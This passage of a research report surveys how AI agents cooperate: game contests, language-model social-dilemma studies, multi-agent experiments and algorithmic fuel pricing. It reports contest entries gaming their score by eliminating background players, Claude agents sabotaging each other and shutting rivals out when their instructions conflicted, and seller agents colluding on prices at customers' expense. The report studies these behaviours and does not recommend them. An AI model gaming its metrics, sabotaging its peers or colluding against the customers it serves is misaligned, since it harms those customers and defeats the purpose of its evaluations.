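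Teams with high focal returns often left the background players with low returns. In one video, two focal agents eliminated the only background player and then shared the territory. They coordinated well with each other, which raised their score under the contest's measure. The winning entry used separate hand-written rules for each game instead of a trained agent. The rules included ways to tell focal players from background players, and the developers kept adjusting them after watching the results.

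Trivedi and colleagues expected entrants to use reinforcement learning and did not plan for hand-written programs that exploited the difference between the two groups. They concluded that using several measures of welfare would have discouraged this better than using one.

### The Concordia Contest

In the next contest, held in 2024, agents talked instead of moving figures on a map. The contest used Concordia, a program that simulates social situations in text. Agents describe what they want to do, and a language model acting as game master decides what happens. Smith and colleagues published the results in December 2025.

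According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, an account by one of the organisers, 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted final agents. All the agents ran on the same small language model, Gemma 2, so the teams competed only on the instructions and code they put around it. There were five settings:

- friends with different preferences choosing a pub;
- merchants haggling over fruit;
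- workers deciding whether to strike;
- two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders;
- reality-show contestants playing games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

To score cooperation in these settings, the organisers divided the possible strategies in advance into cooperative and non-cooperative ones. They also chose the rules and most of the background players so that an agent would do well only by finding opportunities for mutual gain. Smith and colleagues define the ideal score as the share of players who act cooperatively, but the contest based its cooperation scores on each agent's individual return.

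Using an agent's own return in this way is reasonable only with suitable counterparts. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, this measure favours cooperation when the partner plays tit for tat but rewards exploitation when the partner always cooperates. The organisers also included some populations that offered no opportunity to cooperate, to see whether agents would adapt. A high return in those scenarios is better evidence of self-protection than of cooperation.

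The agents first played in 14 hidden scenarios. Smith and colleagues rescaled the scores using the lowest and highest results theoretically possible, so the scores don't depend on which other agents were tested, as they do in Melting Pot. The mean rescaled score was 0.426. Agents averaged close to 90% of the maximum in one scenario, but expected scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario required persuasion, negotiation or following conventions. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that 15 entries outperformed the best baseline agent, but Smith and colleagues found that only five were significantly better.

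The top five entries and that baseline, called the rational agent, then advanced to a cross-play round. The table shows each agent's rank among these six.

| Agent | Hidden scenarios, by Elo | Final round, by Elo | Final round, by three voting methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megamind | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Fluffyagent | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Super agent | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Cgcal | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 5 | 3 | 3 |
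| Rational agent | 6 | 5 | 6 |

In the final round, Elo and all three voting methods agreed on the top three agents and their order, which is good evidence that the choice of aggregation rule did not determine those places. This agreement does not show that the same three would lead with other counterparts, and the earlier round suggests that they might not. In that round's hidden scenarios, Cgcal, the eventual winner, ranked anywhere from second to thirteenth among all the agents, depending on the method.

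Megamind's fall from first to last by Elo is the largest change, and its design may be part of the reason. It chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, while Cgcal looked for common ground while still pursuing its own profit. Chance may also have contributed. The top five were within 26 Elo points of each other in the hidden scenarios, which corresponds to only a 54% chance of the first beating the fifth. In the final round, however, Megamind was 128 points behind Cgcal, which corresponds to a 32% chance of beating it.

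Several participants reported that their agents scored much higher on the public development scenarios than on the hidden ones. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been overfitted to particular scenarios, in which case the low mean would not reflect a basic limit on what language models could do.

### Inferring abilities from scores

A single average may not show why an agent succeeded. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to find out why by estimating a profile of abilities for each entry from the 2023 Melting Pot data.

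The contest organisers had labelled each scenario with the demands it made, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. Tešić and colleagues started with 16 labels and kept seven, after removing duplicates and those that did not go with lower scores. Their model gives each entry an ability θ_j for each demand j, and a base chance ρ that applies whenever a demand is absent:

expected score = λ_1 × λ_2 × … × λ_7,

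where λ_j is θ_j if the scenario makes demand j, and ρ if it does not. Suppose an entry has a base chance of 0.95 and a reciprocity ability of 0.5. Its expected score is 0.95^7, or about 0.70, in a scenario with none of the demands, and 0.95^6 × 0.5, or about 0.37, in one that requires only reciprocity. Multiplication means that strength in one ability cannot fully make up for weakness in another. The researchers worked backwards from the observed scores to find the most plausible values.

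Higher-scoring entries tended to have higher base chances, meaning they did especially well in scenarios with none of these demands. Some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity and for following conventions. Tešić and colleagues conclude that several leading teams may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation. This fits Trivedi and colleagues' observations of the background players, so the profile is more informative than the ranking alone.

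The study does not test whether an inferred ability carries over to different partners. Tešić and colleagues divided each entry's results into blocks of five episodes, fitted the model to 80% of the blocks and tested its predictions on the rest. Most entries had 16 blocks from each of the 51 scenarios, so the model was almost certainly predicting results in scenarios that were also in its fitting data, with the same background players. It still predicted poorly for some entries, and the researchers excluded those profiles from their comparison.

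The labels are also coarse. Two background players in Coins, which was not one of the contest's games, would both count as reciprocal, although one retaliates after losing three coins within 150 steps and the other after losing one. An agent that occasionally takes a partner's coin would go unpunished by the first but set off repeated retaliation by the second, so a reciprocity score estimated with the first would poorly predict results with the second. A stronger test would leave out every scenario with a certain kind of partner, fit the model to the others and predict the missing results. Accurate predictions would justify calling the estimate an ability, at least across the kinds of partner tested.

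### Should everyone use the same counterparts?

*CoopEval*, which has no fixed background population, averages each language model's payoff over all the models tested, on the principle that performance in such games can be measured only relative to some population. Replacing one model can therefore change every average. With fixed background players, adding an agent doesn't change the other agents' unscaled results. Testers can also repeat the test after a developer updates an agent and attribute any difference beyond chance to the update.

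A fixed population can include partners that are rare but important. A sample of ordinary players might contain very few free riders, but a designer can put three of them in one scenario. Because the designer knows how the background agents behave, a low score is easier to explain than one from a tournament among unfamiliar agents. Developers also do not have to give rivals access to unreleased models.

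Someone still has to choose the population, often by judgement. Smith and colleagues based theirs on an intuitive list of human types. *PopGen* (2026) uses four hand-designed test partners for each game. In its hunting game, one chases only rabbits and another only stags, which it cannot catch alone. In a plain average, each partner would count for a quarter, whether or not a quarter of real partners behave that way. Some choices also make part of the result meaningless. In the shared-pool game that Huynh and colleagues studied, the group will miss the target if five partners always give nothing and reach it if five always give the maximum, whatever the tested model does.

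Fixed populations also become outdated. The Concordia organisers chose Gemma 2 in 2024 as a compromise between cost and performance, and agents in use today run on much stronger models. Leibo and colleagues expected to keep Melting Pot current by adding better agents to the background population as learning methods improved. But scores against new counterparts are hard to compare with old scores. Running some unchanged agents against both populations would show how much of a difference in scores comes from the counterparts.

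Keeping the population fixed for longer gives developers more time to fit their agents to it. Hiding the scenarios helps, but less if they resemble the public ones or if developers receive scores from them. Trivedi and colleagues judged that the hidden scenarios in the 2023 contest may have been too similar to the public ones. Teams also had ten days to adjust their agents using scores from 12 hidden scenarios, which were among the 51 that decided the final ranking.

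## Language models in mixed groups

Every agent in the 2024 Concordia Contest ran on the same small language model. In ordinary use, an agent will often deal with agents built on other companies' models, and researchers have begun to test such mixtures. One of the most detailed tests, a collective-risk study that Huynh and colleagues released in October 2026, uses the game introduced earlier, in which six players with 40 units each must together contribute at least 120 over ten rounds or risk losing whatever they have left.

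### One missed payment

The study covers five models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and xAI's Grok 4.20. They played 3,950 games. Copies of one model filled all six seats in 1,450 games, one model played with five scripted partners in 1,000, and two models shared the seats in 1,500.

The table shows how the models did with copies of themselves. The contributions come from games at 10% and 90% risk, and the other columns cover eleven risk levels from 0 to 100%.

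| Model | Average contribution per player | Games reaching the target | Expected payoff per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 100% | 5.0 |

Gemini players almost always contributed 2 units in every round, so their pool reached exactly 120 and never missed the target. When one Qwen player joined five Gemini players, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

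Qwen typically contributes 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. In a group with five Gemini players, the Gemini players contribute 100 units in total and Qwen contributes 18, so the pool ends at 118, one contribution short of the target. When the pool entered the last round needing exactly one equal contribution from every player, Qwen contributed nothing in 92% of cases and Gemini in 0.1%. When playing with copies of itself, Qwen skipped the last contribution as often when the group needed it as when it didn't, so it seems to respond to the round number rather than the state of the pool.

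Groups of Claude players could still succeed with one Qwen player because Claude players usually contribute a little more than they need to. At their average rate, five Claude players contribute about 104.5 units, and Qwen's 18 bring the pool to 122.5. When each model plays only with copies of itself, Claude's surplus is slightly wasteful, and Claude ranks below Gemini on both success and payoff. With one Qwen player in the group, the surplus makes up for Qwen's smaller contribution, and Claude's groups succeed more often than Gemini's.

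Generous partners have the opposite effect. Five Qwen players reached the target in most games with a single Grok player, although Qwen almost never reached it with only copies of itself. The other models also contributed less as the number of Grok players rose. At these risk levels, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed about 20 units with copies of itself but only 10.5 with five Grok players, so a test that scored its contributions would give it about half as much with those partners.

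### Risk made little difference

A group does best by contributing nothing and accepting the chance of a loss when the risk is below 50%, and by reaching the target exactly when the risk is above 50%. Yet four of the five models contributed about the same at every positive risk level when playing with copies of themselves. People who played under these rules in an earlier experiment did respond to the risk. Half of their groups met the target when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%.

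Strong risk aversion might explain why a player pays 20 units when the danger is small, but it cannot explain why every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when the risk was zero, since contributing then costs the player money and helps nobody. Three of the models could usually identify the choice with the higher expected payoff when the researchers asked them separately, but they kept contributing the same amount.

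In the games with scripted partners, for every model except Grok, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in how much the model contributed, while risk explained at most 5%, even counting its combined effect with partner type. Risk would have explained half of the variation for a player that always chose the most profitable response.

The models responded to their partners, but not always well. They played perfectly in 186 of the 1,000 scripted games, and in all of these the best total contribution was an equal share, which most of the models contribute anyway. Qwen and Grok often kept contributing after the outcome was certain. With partners who always contributed the maximum, Grok contributed an average of 16.2 units after the group had reached its target. Some of these wasted contributions may be arithmetic mistakes, because the prompt did not state the running total.

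### Selection in small and large populations

Huynh and colleagues also used the measured payoffs to simulate selection, in which agents tend to copy the model of an agent with a higher payoff. Selection favoured Qwen, the lowest contributor, in a population of six, but it favoured Gemini in a population of thirty at moderate and high risk.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose one Qwen player joins five Gemini players, and they face a 90% risk of losing all their remaining units if the pool falls short of 120. If the pool ends at 118, Qwen has 22 units left and an expected payoff of 2.2, while each Gemini player has 20 left and an expected payoff of 2. Qwen would have been far better off contributing 2 more units and keeping 20. But its expected payoff is still higher than that of the other five players, and a population of six has no one else to compare it with.

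Now suppose there are thirty agents, only one of them Qwen, and groups of six form at random. A Gemini player meets the Qwen player in 5 of every 29 games. It earns 2 in those games and 20 in the rest, or about 16.9 on average, while Qwen still earns 2.2. Gemini players now look much more successful, so other agents copy them. In the researchers' simulations, Gemini overtook Qwen in populations as small as seven or eight.

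At 10% risk, missing the target lowers expected payoffs so little that the lowest contributor can stay ahead in the larger population too. In the same example, Qwen's expected payoff is 19.8, and an average Gemini player's is slightly less than 19.7. The full simulations also favoured Qwen at low risk in both populations.

Selection did not reliably improve results for the group. In the population of six at 90% risk, groups would reach the target in 47% of games if their model were chosen by selection and in 76% if it were chosen at random. Removing one of the five candidates or weakening selection could also change which model won.

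These results come from one game, played ten times under each combination of conditions, with one model per company and prompts in English. No group contained more than two different models. Each model's players sat in adjacent positions, and the arrangement stayed the same throughout each set of ten games, so the effect of a particular mix is hard to separate from the effect of the seating.

### Three aggregation rules and six models

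*CoopEval*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers more games and every possible match-up. Its six entrants are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. They played four social dilemmas:

- the prisoner's dilemma;
- a public goods game for three players;
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns;
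- the traveler's dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other.

The researchers prompted each model to maximise its own points. When the models played a game only once, all except GPT-4o defected almost every time. The researchers therefore added arrangements that can make cooperation profitable, such as repeating the game or letting players agree on payments to one another.

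Because performance in such games is always relative to a population, *CoopEval* reports its results under three aggregation rules:

1. **Mean:** the average payoff over all match-ups, which treats the six models as equally common.
2. **Fitness:** the payoff against the population that remains after 1,000 steps of selection by payoff, starting from equal shares.
3. **Deviation ratings:** the rating method that does not change when testers add copies of an agent.

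The next table gives the results over all four dilemmas when players could make contracts about payments. A payoff of 0 is what players get when everyone defects, and 1 is what they get when everyone cooperates. A model can score above 1 by receiving payments from others.

| Model | Mean | Fitness | Average rank by deviation ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 1.14 | 1.00 | 2.7 |
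| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 1.06 | 0.98 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.78 | 0.71 | 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.37 | 4.8 |

In the combined results, Claude ranked below Qwen when all models were equally common and above it after selection. The margins of error on their two means are almost 0.3, so this reversal could be due to chance. The change was larger in the public goods game with contracts, where Qwen had the second-highest payoff at the start and the second-lowest after selection. Qwen may have profited from partners that later became rare. According to the study, Claude could be too generous under contracts, but this usually stopped being a problem once models that sometimes defected, including Qwen, had become less common.

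How long partners stayed together also mattered. In the repeated games, each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, and players could see what had happened in the last three rounds. When each player kept the same partner, the models recovered 59% of the possible gain from cooperation. When partners changed every round, the figure fell to 32% if players saw their new partner's recent record, and to 23% if they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners.

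The same six models took part in both versions, so a list of counterparts and their frequencies would not have predicted this drop. The models' ranking also changed, though the margins of error are again large. Gemini without reasoning had the highest mean with a constant partner and the lowest with changing partners, while Qwen rose from fifth to first. The arrangement also changed the information players had, and the models used it poorly. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record.

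### Strategies written in advance

Running a language model for every move is expensive, which limits the size of these groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, instead had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini describe complete strategies and then turn each one into a short program. Half of the instructions were for a strategy that served the group ("Collective") and half for one that served the player ("Selfish"). This produced 9,216 programs for three games: a public goods game, a version of the collective-risk game, and a game with a shared resource that shrinks if players take too much.

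The researchers first mixed Collective and Selfish programs from the same model in groups of 4 to 256. Every model's groups did worse when Selfish programs replaced most of the Collective ones, but no model's groups declined least in every setting. In the public goods game, Gemini's groups did well even when every program was Selfish, while GPT's Selfish groups came close to the lowest possible result. With the shared resource, Gemini's groups of four did well in every mix, but a group of 64 reached only half of the possible welfare even when every program was Collective.

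The groups did best when about half of their programs were Collective, because this version of the collective-risk game requires only half of a group's members to contribute in each round, and any further contributions are wasted.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could copy the model and instruction of someone with a higher payoff. The table shows the share of users with Collective programs at the end and the welfare they achieved. A welfare of 0% is the lowest total payoff the game allows, and 100% is the highest.

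| Game | Groups of 4: Collective share | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: Collective share | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Huynh and colleagues found that enlarging the population while keeping groups at six helped the model that contributed its share. Willis and colleagues kept the population at 512 and found that enlarging the groups helped low contributors. The same explanation fits both results. When small groups form at random within a large population, some happen to contain mostly cooperators, and these groups earn enough for others to copy them. If there is only one group, or if groups are so large that they all have nearly the same mix, cooperators do not get this advantage and low contributors earn more.

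In *CoopEval*, by contrast, selection raised payoffs from repeated play with one partner from 59% to 99% of the possible gain. A player in a two-person match can punish a partner that defects. In a group of 64, a player who stops contributing punishes everyone and barely affects the defector. The programs in this study also saw only how many players had cooperated, not which ones.

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), an earlier study by the same lead researcher, used written strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) extended it to newer models. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. The researcher then simulated selection by payoff in a population of 12 agents until only one attitude was left, and repeated this 500 times for each starting mix. The table shows how often aggressive strategies took over when the models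 wrote them from a direct prompt. In the columns with errors, each move had a 10% chance of flipping.

| Model | 4 of each attitude | 4 of each, with errors | 8 aggressive, 2 of each other | 8 aggressive, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |

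If payoffs had no effect, aggressive strategies would take over in 33% of runs from the equal mix and 67% from the aggressive majority. Every figure in the table is below the corresponding baseline, so cooperative and neutral strategies had some advantage in all four conditions, though its size varied greatly. Claude's strategies resisted an aggressive majority best when there were no errors, and GPT's did best when there were errors. Each population mixed attitudes within one model, so these results are not evidence about what happens when Claude's strategies meet GPT's.

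Each company's model had also coded its own written strategies, so differences in programming skill could have affected the results. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), a follow-up on four Chinese models, used one fixed model to write all the code. In runs that started from the equal mix and had no errors, aggressive strategies took over 1% of the time for Qwen3-Max and 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Cooperative strategies were the most frequent winners in 6 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, and in 9 when a different model wrote the code. Many of the 12 were near-ties between cooperative and neutral strategies, so small differences in the code could change the winner.

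### When only the number of agents changes

Group size can matter even when every agent is the same. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which randomly paired agents each choose one of two words. Both gain 100 points if their choices match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and over time the population usually settles on one word.

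To simulate large populations, the researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each word for every possible memory, then used those probabilities in place of the model. They did this for GPT-4o and three models with downloadable weights. For one pair of words, GPT-4o populations settled on the more popular word in 60% of runs with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and 100% with 1,000.

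In a small population, a few early matches can establish either word. These chance effects usually cancel out in a large population, where a slight tendency in how agents respond to their memories decides the result. Testing a single agent does not always reveal this tendency. A Llama 3.1 agent with no memory of earlier rounds leans towards "straight" when asked to choose between "straight" and "gay", but populations of six or more favour "gay".

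The group size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A test with ten copies may therefore poorly predict how a thousand will behave, and testers have no general rule for how many they need. The game rewards only coordination, so these thresholds do not carry over to social dilemmas.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that group size also affected practical work in experiments with Claude models. Groups of 10 to 80 agents wrote a text-based computer game together. In larger groups, a smaller share of the agents' proposed changes made it into the shared code, and the drop was steepest for two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Agents running some newer models avoided this problem mostly by not editing one another's files.

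### Good alone, worse together

In the lever game and in Hanabi, agents did best with copies of themselves because they had trained together and learned the same conventions. Copies of a language model have the same training but have usually not practised with each other, so they may still have to agree on how to communicate. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they can do this.

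Two agents had to find a route through a maze on a six-by-six grid. Each saw a map with about half of the squares hidden, and together the maps showed the whole maze. The agents could talk freely but had to agree on every move. The score was the fraction of the distance to the goal that they covered.

About half of the 32 models in the study solved nearly every maze alone when they could see the full map. Almost all the models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone, even though the two copies together had the same information as a single agent given both partial maps. Some failures came from simple misunderstandings. In one game, an agent gave positions as row and column, and its copy read them as column and row.

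In mixed pairs, the score depended on which model spoke first as well as on the partner's ability. Paired with copies of themselves, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.88 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.39. Together they scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 opened, it usually set out a clear system of coordinates. When the weaker model opened vaguely, o3 tended to adopt its style.

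A pair can also score lower than either model does with a copy of itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.36 with a copy, but 0.32 or 0.28 with GPT-4.1 mini, depending on which model began. These differences are within the margins of error, but they don't support treating the weaker model's score with a copy as a safe minimum for the pair. Flash-Lite also scored no higher with the stronger GPT-4.1 than with a copy, but it scored at least 0.61 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

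Anthropic found a similar gap between individual and group performance with newer models. Groups of four copies of the same model had to choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only individual members knew favoured the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of episodes, and groups of the other Claude models in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time.

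In another experiment, Anthropic had an agent choose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. If all the scouts had been honest, the test would have shown a much smaller gap between the models.

### Copies with conflicting instructions

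The agents in these tasks shared a goal. Anthropic also studied what happens when copies of one model receive instructions that cannot all be carried out. Three agents had to convert the same software, each into a different programming language, and none initially knew about the others. The researchers ran 120 episodes of up to four hours for each Claude model.

All the models soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them, and they began to interfere with one another's work. The researchers sorted the episodes into four outcomes:

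- **truce**, when all the agents agreed to a settlement;
- **force**, when one agent shut the others out;
- **passivity**, when all but one agent gave up;
- **not settled**, when the conflict was still going on at the end.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of episodes. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. The final outcome can leave out earlier conflict. In some of the Mythos episodes, one agent first won by force and later reversed its actions.

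These results come from groups of copies and do not show what a mixed group would do. A truce needs the agreement of all three agents, so replacing one copy of Mythos 5 with a less accommodating model might prevent it, much as one Qwen player was enough to make a group of Gemini players miss its target. Alternatively, two agents offering a truce might calm the third. Passivity is even harder to interpret, because an agent that backs down may end the conflict quickly among copies but would lose its work if paired with a more forceful agent. Anthropic notes that agents outside the laboratory will presumably not all be Claude models, and expects their behaviour to vary more.

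In the same report, three to eight agents sold identical goods that cost each of them 10 per unit, and each agent tried to maximise its own profit. In theory, sellers in this position undercut one another until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they almost immediately began to discuss keeping prices up, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Without a channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

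Similarity probably made it easier for the sellers to match prices, since agents that reason alike can settle on the same price without discussing it. Reasoning alike can also hurt agents. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic found that the agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which greatly reduced their rewards. Whether matching prices counts as good cooperation depends on whose payoff the test includes, because the sellers as a group did well at their customers' expense.

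### Partner effects and prompt effects

Some results hold across all the populations in a study. Grok 4.20 had the lowest payoff when grouped with copies of itself, and in mixed groups it earned less than whichever model it was grouped with. In *CoopEval*, GPT-4o ranked last or second to last under all three aggregation rules in repeated play with one partner, in games with mediators and in games with contracts. In the extension to newer models, Zúñiga Bolívar found that when the population started from the equal mix, errors made an aggressive takeover more likely for every combination of model and prompt.

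Other results do not carry over from one setting to another. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite appeared completely reliable until it had a Qwen partner. GPT-5.4 Mini resisted aggressive takeovers better than the other models when errors were present, but its Selfish programs produced the worst groups in the public goods game. The two GPT-5.4 Mini results involved different games and instructions as well as different partners, so the difference cannot be attributed to partners alone.

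Changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the partner. Huynh and colleagues tested copies of each model at zero risk with three prompts. The first, the original, used the term "climate account" and included a target that the group "must" reach. The second used neutral wording, and the third combined neutral wording with a statement that only the player's own payoff mattered. The table shows the average contribution per player.

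| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, own payoff stated as the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

The moral tone of the original prompt made little difference, but stating the goal nearly eliminated contributions from Claude and Gemini. Prompts also affected Qwen's last-round behaviour. When the researchers removed two phrases that hinted at an equal split, Qwen's average contribution rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units at 10% and 90% risk, and its groups began to reach the target. All the mixed groups used the original prompt, so a group of five Gemini players and one Qwen player might succeed much more often with a different prompt.

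When all six players are copies of the same agent, changing their prompt changes the behavior of both the focal agent and its five partners, so the test cannot fully separate the two effects. To measure the effect of the prompt alone, testers would have to change it for one player and keep the other five the same.

Measuring the partner's effect requires the reverse design, in which the focal agent's information stays the same while the partner changes. In *SAGE*, Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this with the board game Splendor. The model DeepSeek-V3.2 had improved over several rounds of play against an opponent labelled Doubao. The researchers then secretly replaced Doubao with other models while keeping the label and the record of past games, and DeepSeek's advantage shrank. This suggests that it had learned to play against Doubao in particular. The design is more useful than the result,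 because the researchers tested only one pair of models, chosen in advance, and their abstract describes the improvement in competitive play as general.

The written strategies allow a fuller comparison because each program can be paired with programs that the same model wrote under a different instruction. The next table, based on figures from Zúñiga Bolívar, shows how often two models' strategies cooperated when there were no errors.

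| Model and instruction | With aggressive partners | With cooperative partners |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, aggressive | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, cooperative | 30% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, aggressive | 1% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, cooperative | 3% | 100% |

For GPT-5.4 Mini, the instruction changes the cooperation rate by about 2 percentage points with aggressive partners and by 97 with cooperative ones. A tester who used only aggressive partners would conclude that the instruction hardly mattered. The size of the prompt's effect depends on the partner, and vice versa. In this comparison, the partners came from the same model as the focal strategy. Huynh and colleagues used models from other companies as partners but only one prompt, so neither study measures what happens when an agent has both new instructions and an unfamiliar partner model.

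## Evidence from algorithms in real markets

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the agents, their counterparts and usually the payoffs. Pricing software provides evidence from outside the laboratory, because companies use it to set real prices against rivals they did not choose. Sellers in a market face a social dilemma among themselves, in which undercutting a rival means defecting.

### German petrol stations

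Since 2013, petrol stations in Germany have had to report every price change in real time to a public authority, so that drivers can find the cheapest fuel. Pricing software can use the same data to track nearby rivals' prices. Programs that learn from past prices and sales became widely available in 2017, and their developers say that most customers let them run without human intervention. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied how the software affected margins, the difference between the retail and wholesale price.

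Stations do not announce that they have bought pricing software, so the researchers had to infer it from the prices. In an article of the same title, Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the study's four authors, describe the method:

1. Track four aspects of each station's behaviour: how often it changes its price in a day, how fast it responds to rivals, and how strongly it responds to oil-price shocks and to local weather.
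2. For each aspect, find the week with the clearest break from the station's earlier behaviour.
3. Count the station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks occur within four weeks of each other.

About 20% of stations met this test. Most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when developers were promoting the software, which suggests that the method mostly identifies real adopters. It will still misclassify some stations, such as one that hired a more active manager that summer.

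An earlier version of the study (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes the data, which cover every station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018. It also gives the most useful comparison, between markets with exactly two stations.

| Adopters in a two-station market | Who competes | Change in the market's average margin |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Two human price setters | (baseline) |
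| One | A human and an algorithm | None |
| Both | Two algorithms | Up 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38% |

Suppose the software raised its own station's margin by the same amount whatever the rival did. Two adopters raise the market's average by 38%, so one adopter should raise it by about 19%. In fact, the average did not change when only one station adopted. The effect of one station's software therefore seems to depend on whether the other station has it too. A trial against a human rival would have suggested that the software had no effect on the market's margins. (The average doesn't show how the two stations divided the profits, so a lone adopter may still have gained at its rival's expense.)

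The researchers found no significant change in margins at stations with no competitor in their postcode. If the software worked mainly by predicting demand better, it should have raised margins at those stations too.

The final version extends the comparison to markets with three stations and again finds that margins rise only if all the stations adopt. Clark and Ershov estimate that adoption raises margins by roughly 15% on average, and by almost 40% in two- and three-station markets where every station adopts. The size of the increase is less certain than the finding that it requires every station to adopt. A notice for a 2024 talk by Ershov, MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), gives 30% for the same markets. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) quotes 28% for two-station markets and 9% for all stations with competitors, but these figures come from a 2020 draft.

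### How the software may keep prices up

When every station in a market had adopted pricing algorithms, a station became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a price increase. The 2021 version also found that in two-station markets where both had adopted, the more expensive station became less likely to undercut the cheaper one.

This resembles the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A seller gains from undercutting only until its rival responds, so faster responses shorten each round and give later rounds more weight. This raises w in Axelrod's condition and makes cooperation between the sellers easier to sustain. A person who checks prices once a day gives an undercutting rival a day of extra sales, while software may reduce that to a few minutes.

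Ordinary competitive shops also match price cuts, so matching alone does not prove collusion. The timing is more suggestive, because margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing software. This fits earlier simulations by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, in which learning algorithms took a long time to settle on stable strategies. If the stations' software was still learning during that year, its policy was changing, and a test in the first few months would have missed the effect.

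Stations choose whether to adopt the software, and those that do may differ from the rest in ways that also affect margins. The case for a causal effect therefore depends heavily on a statistical step in which the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. They reasoned that headquarters decides whether to support the software without regard to conditions at any single station. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, rated the 2020 draft only weakly positive because its effects were significant only with this step. Assad and colleagues argue that a simple comparison probably understates the effect. But if a brand changed its pricing policy for other reasons at about the same time, the researchers could wrongly attribute the result to the software.

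Nobody outside the companies knows which pricing programs the stations used. Two stations might have the same program, as in self-play, or different ones, as in cross-play. If they share a supplier, its software might also draw on data from both stations, which would make coordination easier than between separate programs. Clark and Ershov call for a census of pricing software to distinguish these possibilities, because they have different implications for regulators.

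The rules have changed since the study as well. *Tackling High Fuel Prices* (Rengier and Preetz, 2026) describes a new German law that allows stations to raise prices only once a day, and *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* (2026) specifies that this happens at noon. A station that cuts its price at one o'clock now can't raise it again for 23 hours, so the margins from 2016 to 2018 are a poor guide to what the same software would do today.

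### Fast and slow online retailers

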